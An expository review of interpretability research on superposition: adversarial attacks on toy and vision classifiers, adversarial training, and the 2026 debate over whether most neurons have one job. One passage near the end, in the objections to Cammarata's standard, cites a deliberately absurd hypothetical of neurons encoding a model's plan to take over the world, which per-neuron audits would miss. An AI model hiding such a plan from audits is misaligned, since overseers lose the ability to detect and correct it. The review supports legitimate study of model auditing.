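*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) studied a task in which they could check the right answer after every attack. Each input contains some evidence for each of k classes, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. A network without ReLUs compresses the evidence into m numbers and then calculates a score for each class.

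The five-spoke code shows what can go wrong. Suppose five classes A to E have directions spaced evenly around a circle, in that order, and an attacker wants the network to mistake an A for a B. The most effective small change alters the evidence for each class in proportion to its overlap with w_B − w_A:

| Class | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative change in evidence | −0.69 | +0.69 | +1.12 | 0 | −1.12 |

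The largest changes are to C and E, which don't affect whether the input is an A or a B. If the change has a total size of ε, the gap between the network's scores for A and B shrinks by 1.86ε, while the gap between the actual evidence for A and for B shrinks by only 0.74ε. The network can therefore switch to B while A is still correct. With five perpendicular directions, both gaps shrink by 1.41ε, so the network changes its answer only when the correct answer changes.

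The experiments matched this prediction. When the layer was as wide as the number of classes, the classes had perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. In narrower layers, attacks did succeed, and their directions were close to the predicted ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30, compared with about zero for random changes. That similarity alone is weak support for superposition, because the same formula gives the best attack on any linear network, whether or not its directions overlap. The failed attacks at full width are more convincing, as is a test in which Stevinson and colleagues kept one class perpendicular to the others during training. Attacks between the other classes then did not affect that class's evidence.

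Overlap could also explain why an attack designed for one network often works on another. Stevinson and colleagues' models arranged their classes more similarly to one another when the data were more correlated. Attacks carried over from one model to another 5% of the time with independent inputs, 33% with correlated pairs, and 98% when a global pattern of correlation fixed the arrangement almost completely.

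They then trained vision transformers to classify images, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. They checked whether the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack changed the scores of classes other than the true class and the attacker's target. For example, an attack that made a model classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". The table shows the correlation between the predicted and actual changes.

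| Width divided by number of classes | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.33 |

Overlap predicts the side effects of attacks best in narrow layers. We should expect some of this trend, because a layer with nearly perpendicular classes has few side effects to predict. The narrowest CIFAR-10 network was also much less accurate (59%, compared with 89% at full width), although another architecture that kept its accuracy better showed the same trend in overlap. The correlations describe the pattern of the attacks and don't measure how often they succeed.

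A wide layer can behave like a narrow one. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks of width 384 on CIFAR-10, with no narrow layer, and raised the weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0. The number of dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variation in the activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

Weight decay had the opposite effect on overlap in Liu and colleagues' toy model, where it made the layer drop features. The difference may be that a classifier has to score all ten classes. When weight decay leaves it with fewer than ten useful dimensions, it can't easily drop a class, so the classes have to overlap.

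Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that networks can be vulnerable for other reasons too.

### Does training against attacks remove features?

If overlap makes a network vulnerable, making the network robust should reduce the overlap. The usual way to make a network robust is adversarial training, which includes inputs altered to fool the network in the training data. Elhage and colleagues tried it briefly on their toy models but put it aside because it was complex and resource-intensive.

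Gorton and Lewis found, as expected, that adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension in their toy models. The ordinary models had about twice as much interference between features as the robust ones. All the models had a width of 20, so the robust models represented fewer features. Gorton and Lewis see this as a possible reason why adversarial training tends to make networks less accurate on ordinary inputs.

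Gorton and Lewis also examined versions of ResNet-18, an image classifier, trained on ImageNet photographs with different strengths of adversarial training. They estimated the amount of superposition by training sparse autoencoders on the activations. With the same number of active components, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they can think of no other explanation. But another possible explanation is that adversarial training made the activations vary along fewer dimensions, which would make them easier to reconstruct even if the features had never overlapped.

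A second test measured how attacks change the number of autoencoder components an image activates in the last stage of the network. An ordinary image activated 126 on average, while an image altered by a strong attack activated 351. We would expect this increase if attacks work by activating many interfering features. A weaker, single-step attack hardly changed the number, at 128.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, got a different answer. They also used sparse autoencoders, but counted "effective features". If pᵢ is component i's share of the total activation over many inputs, the count is

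F = exp(−the sum over i of pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Four components with equal shares count as four effective features. If one of them has 97% of the activation and the others have 1% each, the count is about 1.2. Dividing this count, F, by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition. A value above 1 means the layer has more effective features than neurons. Across 100 toy models with known features, this measure correlated at 0.94 with one calculated from the true weights.

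In one test, researchers narrowed small transformers that reverse or sort a sequence. The number of effective features per neuron rose to about 1 and then stopped. In even narrower layers, the networks lost features and eventually failed at the task. The researchers suggest that these features are active too often to share neurons.

Bereska and colleagues then applied adversarial training to several types of image classifier. The number of effective features rose or fell depending on the difficulty of the task and the size of the network. It up to doubled with two classes and fell by up to 60% with ten. Networks with only 8 hidden neurons lost features on every task, while those with 512 gained them even with ten classes. In ResNet-18, trained on the small CIFAR-10 images, the early layers lost up to half their features and the deepest layers gained up to four times as many. When the researchers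 cut the network to a quarter of its width, the gains in the deepest layers disappeared.

They call these two patterns scarcity and abundance. A network with spare capacity can add features that help it resist attacks, while one short of capacity has to reduce the number of features it represents. Several results don't fit these patterns neatly. For example, moderate adversarial training sometimes raised the number of features, and stronger training then lowered it below the starting point.

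The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so Gorton and Lewis's networks could be in the scarcity regime, where Bereska and colleagues also expect features to disappear. More effective features also don't always mean more overlap. A layer of 512 neurons can go from 50 features to 100 and still give each one its own dimension. Bereska and colleagues advise using their counts only for comparison, because they depend on the autoencoder's size and sparsity penalty. Comparing counts can't show whether a layer has passed the point where features must overlap.

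Applying both measures to the same networks, at several widths, would show whether the disagreement comes from the measures or from the tasks. It would not show whether superposition causes vulnerability or the reverse. In a toy model, researchers can change the amount of superposition and see how robustness changes. Gorton and Lewis point out that they cannot control superposition this way in a real network, so they can't tell how much of the network's vulnerability is due to it.

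## The claim that most neurons have one main job

Researchers who blame superposition for a network's errors assume that trained networks pack unrelated features together. Cammarata, one of the people who first proposed this, changed his mind in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026. He argued that he and others had misread the classic examples, and that most neurons in modern networks have one main job.

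Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* in 2020, now works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. It was valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. The claim suits Goodfire's business, but it also means giving up a view that Cammarata helped establish. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

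### A second look at the cat-and-car neuron

In 2020, the team failed to find a shape common to cat faces and car fronts that could explain neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1. Cammarata later returned to the same images, spent a few seconds asking what single thing they might show, and settled on a V shape. The neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes lower its activation, according to IBTimes UK. It fires for pool tables too, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. In a passage from the essay quoted by the blogger thezvi in *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata says that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred such neurons, each detecting a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects.

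The new images are stronger evidence than the new label. Any two things have some property in common, so a label invented after seeing the cats and cars would be weak evidence by itself. But nobody would have predicted the flames from the label "cats or cars", and the dobermann and the snail show that the neuron doesn't respond to every animal. The V shape also explains the cat legs that the 2020 team found, though less obviously. The neuron could still respond both to V shapes in general and to cats more strongly than their outline would explain. Researchers could test this by checking which label better predicts the neuron's activation on a random sample of photographs.

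Cammarata also rejects the other famous example, in which a car detector passes its signal to neurons that mainly detect dogs. He and Olah found this circuit in 2019 and took it to mean that the network was storing the car signal among the dog neurons for later layers to read. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. He never saw another circuit like it, and to his knowledge nobody has published one.

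This is a serious objection, because sharing neurons saves space only if later layers can separate the features again. The closest example in a language model may be Gurnee and colleagues' three neurons for "social security", but answering Cammarata would also require tracing the later neurons that use the sum of those three.

### How one neuron comes to have several triggers

Many neurons respond to things that look unrelated. Cammarata attributes most of these cases to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns one pattern and then starts responding to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only the first and last triggers would think the neuron was mixing unrelated things. *Multimodal Neurons*, which Cammarata co-wrote, described the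 idea in 2021, before he had watched neurons develop during training.

Under superposition, features share a neuron because they rarely occur together, so their meanings need not be related, whereas under recursive generalization they share it because they are similar, at least in how the network represents them. A third explanation, incidental polysemanticity, is that two features end up on the same neuron by chance at the start of training. Comparing saved copies of a network from different points in training could help distinguish these explanations, since a neuron that generalizes should acquire its triggers through a chain of related steps. Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1 and followed the hardest-to-interpret neurons he could find. He reports that they expanded to adjacent features, although deciding what counts as adjacent still requires human judgment.

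Other neurons look polysemantic because of the tools researchers use to study them. In a large language model, Cammarata found a neuron that fired mostly on "pr" but also on some Bengali text and on web addresses in Base64, a way of encoding data as ordinary characters. When he decoded the addresses, he found "pr" words in them. A neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to have unrelated jobs because the analysis tool covered only the text before each activation. The neuron often fired when the model was predicting "boat" as the next word.

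The decoded addresses are a good example because anyone can check them. But the argument becomes harder to test if researchers can blame every odd neuron on bad tools or a lack of imagination. In the passages that thezvi quotes, Cammarata also lists superposition as a possible reason for a puzzling neuron. He concludes that networks group similar things nearly everywhere, or at least often enough that the exceptions don't hinder the study of networks.

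### What made InceptionV1 look so messy

Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, which helped convince researchers that networks were tangled. Cammarata blames both the architecture, which he says made the later layers "overflow", and interpretability tools that made the problem look worse. He retrained the network with newer architectural features designed to help deep layers learn. He kept the training data and the network's size the same, but 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret.

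If the judgements of these neurons are sound, a shortage of neurons alone can't explain why the original layer was so hard to read. Jermyn and colleagues had already shown in toy networks that changing the training method can make neurons more monosemantic at the same width. Still, the new architecture may also have changed what the last layer had to represent, and a layer that has to hold more features is shorter of space even if it has the same number of neurons.

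Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly interpretable. In small versions, one neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds. This experiment is close to the test of width that was missing in 2020.

A small network of this kind still has too few neurons, so it represents "car" without distinguishing between kinds of car, much as the toy models merged correlated features when they ran out of dimensions.

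### The audits

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata and his colleagues estimated that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. These groups add up to about 100%, so any pole with two clearly unrelated jobs would have to be among the unexplained few. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

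*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) explains that a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. The distinction matters because neurons in many newer language models can be strongly positive on some inputs and strongly negative on others. Each of these neurons multiplies two weighted sums, one of which, the gate, first passes through a smooth function similar to the ReLU. When the gate is open, the product takes the sign of the other sum.

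Counting poles makes neurons look cleaner than counting whole neurons would. If a neuron is positive for cats and negative for tax law, it counts as two clean poles, even though the neuron has two jobs. In the toy models, the simplest example of superposition was two features with opposite directions on one neuron, so a high percentage of clean poles can't rule out this kind of superposition.

In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The project examined GPT-2 XL, an early language model with 307,200 neurons, according to Hindustan Times. Cammarata has since used newer AI tools to examine a random sample of 500 of those neurons, and judges that about 70% have one main meaning.

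| Model | Year | Unit and standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 2023 | Neurons that the automated project could interpret | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2026 | Neurons with one main meaning | about 70% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2026 | Poles with one main job | about 90% |

The first and last rows differ in the model, the unit, the tools and the question, so their figures of 1.7% and 90% aren't directly comparable, as thezvi also points out. The second row is more useful because it covers the same model as the first, GPT-2 XL. That model hasn't changed since 2023, so the rise to 70% must come from better explanations, a different standard, or both. Sampling error would move the figure by only about four percentage points either way, but how people or AI systems decide what counts as one meaning could move it much further.

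Cammarata acknowledges this problem, saying that the share depends on the depth of the layer, how many weak activations the audit includes and what counts as one thing. For example, an auditor has to decide whether two related idioms in different languages are one meaning or two. In the sets he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, but he based that figure on strong activations and fairly small samples. He once removed the overall score from the essay, but early readers wanted at least a rough number.

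### Strong and weak activations

Audits that concentrate on strong activations could miss the sharing they are meant to detect. In the toy networks that computed absolute values, many neurons served one feature strongly and several others weakly. An auditor who saw only the strongest activations might conclude that such a neuron served a single feature.

Cammarata expects a neuron's weak activations to be related to its main job. For example, the *Titanic* neuron responds weakly to other voyages and the steam technology of the period, and a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to people connected with him.

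A technical companion paper co-authored by Cammarata, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested how much the weak activations matter in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the selected experts to zero for each token raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's effect on later layers came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

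This is a good reason to give strong activations more weight, although 2.9% isn't negligible. For a model with a loss of 2, it would add 0.058 to the loss and lower the typical probability that the model assigns to the correct next token by nearly 6%. An average over ordinary text can also hide a large effect on a few rare inputs, which might matter most to a researcher worried about unusual behaviour.

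### What a short description can predict

Tigges and colleagues judged neurons by their function as well as by the text that activates them. They traced which earlier neurons drive a given activation and which later neurons use it, then sorted these circuits into groups, which they call modes. A neuron that responds to two subjects might have one mode if later layers always use it in the same way, and two if they don't. Most neurons had only one mode, or had one that accounted for an overwhelming share of their effect. Tigges and colleagues still describe some neurons as "genuinely polysemantic".

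They then had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write short descriptions of them. Another model used the descriptions to judge whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and it was right 95% of the time, with random text as the comparison. In a harder test, the model estimated the neuron's activation on each token. For strong activations, these estimates repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

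A description can be much too broad and still reach 95% in this test. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is right about 95% of the passages where it does and 95% of those where it doesn't. Among 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly identify 95 of the 100 that strongly activate the neuron and wrongly pick about 5,000 others. The token-by-token test is stronger evidence, but it still leaves just over a quarter of the repairable damage unexplained, even for strong activations.

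An accurate description of a neuron can cover more than one thing. "Cats or the fronts of cars" is short and could predict a neuron's activation well, but the neuron would still be polysemantic. The tests of the descriptions show that researchers can predict what many neurons do. The evidence for the separate claim that a neuron has one job comes from the modes.

### One output for unrelated inputs

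Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons add to the network. Their method relies on the fact that a neuron's contribution to the residual stream is always its activation multiplied by one fixed vector, as they explain in *Part 2*.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds both to questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to questions about the author of the fourth Gospel. The subjects are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to say "John". Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

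The "John" neuron is polysemantic by the usual definition because it responds to two different inputs, but it has one job if judged by its output. If both inputs should lead to the same word, the network doesn't need to tell them apart afterward, so there is no reason to expect a later layer to separate them, as one would have to under superposition.

The 1% rate is therefore evidence only that neurons with mixed inputs often have an understandable output. It isn't the rate of polysemantic neurons in the older sense, and it doesn't confirm the 90% figure from the other study. The finding has some practical value. In their second article, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. These generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

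### Objections to the standard

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found Cammarata's work interesting but objected that its standard for a single meaning was too loose. IBTimes UK reports that several of the examples still looked polysemantic to him, and he called the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". One of the essay's most enthusiastic readers called it a major moment in scientific history, but according to a comment that the blogger thezvi quotes, interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, thought it was just "fine". The blogger himself considers the work an important advance in understanding neurons but sees no sign that interpretability will soon be solved.

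Cammarata answers the first objection by saying that why things share a neuron matters more than whether we count them as one meaning or two. He also suggests that polysemanticity is often "more a claim about the observer than the neuron". This response is fair when a single rule, such as "words starting with 'pr'", covers every trigger, but less convincing when only a chain of associations links the triggers. "Iy" and "do it yourself" share a history in that neuron, but a researcher who sees it fire still can't tell which one was in the text.

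A second difficulty is that a convincing explanation may fit only the text it came from. Shone and Dunlap cite 2021 work by Bolukbasi and colleagues as evidence that explanations of neurons change when researchers switch datasets. Top examples can also mislead, because a random mixture of neurons often reaches its highest values when one of the strongest neurons in the mixture fires, so its top examples may look as if they belong to a single concept. Scores for neurons are therefore most informative when compared with scores for random mixtures, and Tigges and colleagues include baselines of this kind.

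Nanda also worries that even if we understand much of what a neuron does, it is hard to guarantee that we have found everything. Hindustan Times recounts his example of a neuron for pointed objects that becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The example is deliberately absurd, but an audit that examines neurons one at a time would miss anything that only a combination of them represents.

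### More neurons to read in larger models

Understanding each neuron also helps less if a model uses very many of them at once. Tigges and colleagues had accepted a 2.9% increase in loss. A pseudonymous group, inneratom-ai, measured how many neurons other models need to stay within that limit, testing 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters.

In the four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed for each token still rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. This increase was smaller in the other families, ranging from 1.4-fold in Granite to about sixfold in Qwen3.

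If 3% of the neurons in the largest Gemma model were as hard to explain as the leftover poles in Qwen3-32B, more than 8,000 unexplained neurons would contribute to a typical token. This is only an illustration, since it mixes figures from two models, but it shows how auditors could explain nearly every neuron and still leave a lot of the computation behind each token unexplained.

The same group also questioned whether mixture-of-experts models are representative of neurons in general. Neurons in these models' experts look unusually selective, but the router sorts the tokens before they reach the neurons. In two such models, the researchers replaced the router's groups with groups from a standard clustering method. The neurons looked almost as selective as before, so the sorting accounted for much of the apparent selectivity in those models. The researchers haven't yet repeated the test on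 the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, and they warn that its router may behave differently. They also plan a study to test the 90% figure, which their measurements of loss don't address.

### Tidy neurons and a crowded residual stream

If every neuron in a language model had one job, that would be strong evidence against arbitrary packing of features within the layers of neurons. The residual stream could still hold more features than it has dimensions, because it is much narrower than the layers that write to it.

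Each of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers has 6,400 neurons, but the residual stream they write to has only 1,600 dimensions. Even if every neuron in a layer had one job and a different output, some would have to write along overlapping directions. Giving the neurons more distinct jobs would, if anything, make the stream more crowded.

Superposition requires more than overlap, because later layers must also be able to recover the features. The figures for Gemma 3 suggest that later layers couldn't recover every neuron's contribution separately. The largest model has 62 layers of 21,504 neurons and a residual stream of 5,376 dimensions. If it needs 286,000 neurons for a token, that is about 4,600 per layer. With equally strong activations and the best possible arrangement of directions, the typical interference in reading any one of them by projection would be about 0.8, compared with a signal of 1. This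 counts only one layer's neurons, but the stream adds up the outputs of all earlier layers.

Real activations vary in strength, so later layers may be able to read the strongest ones. Otherwise they probably read sums of contributions from many neurons, as when several neurons all make the word "John" more likely. Some facts also seem to depend on many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of the neurons involved represented related concepts. The number of features in the residual stream could therefore be far smaller than the number of neurons with one main job, but still larger than the number of dimensions.
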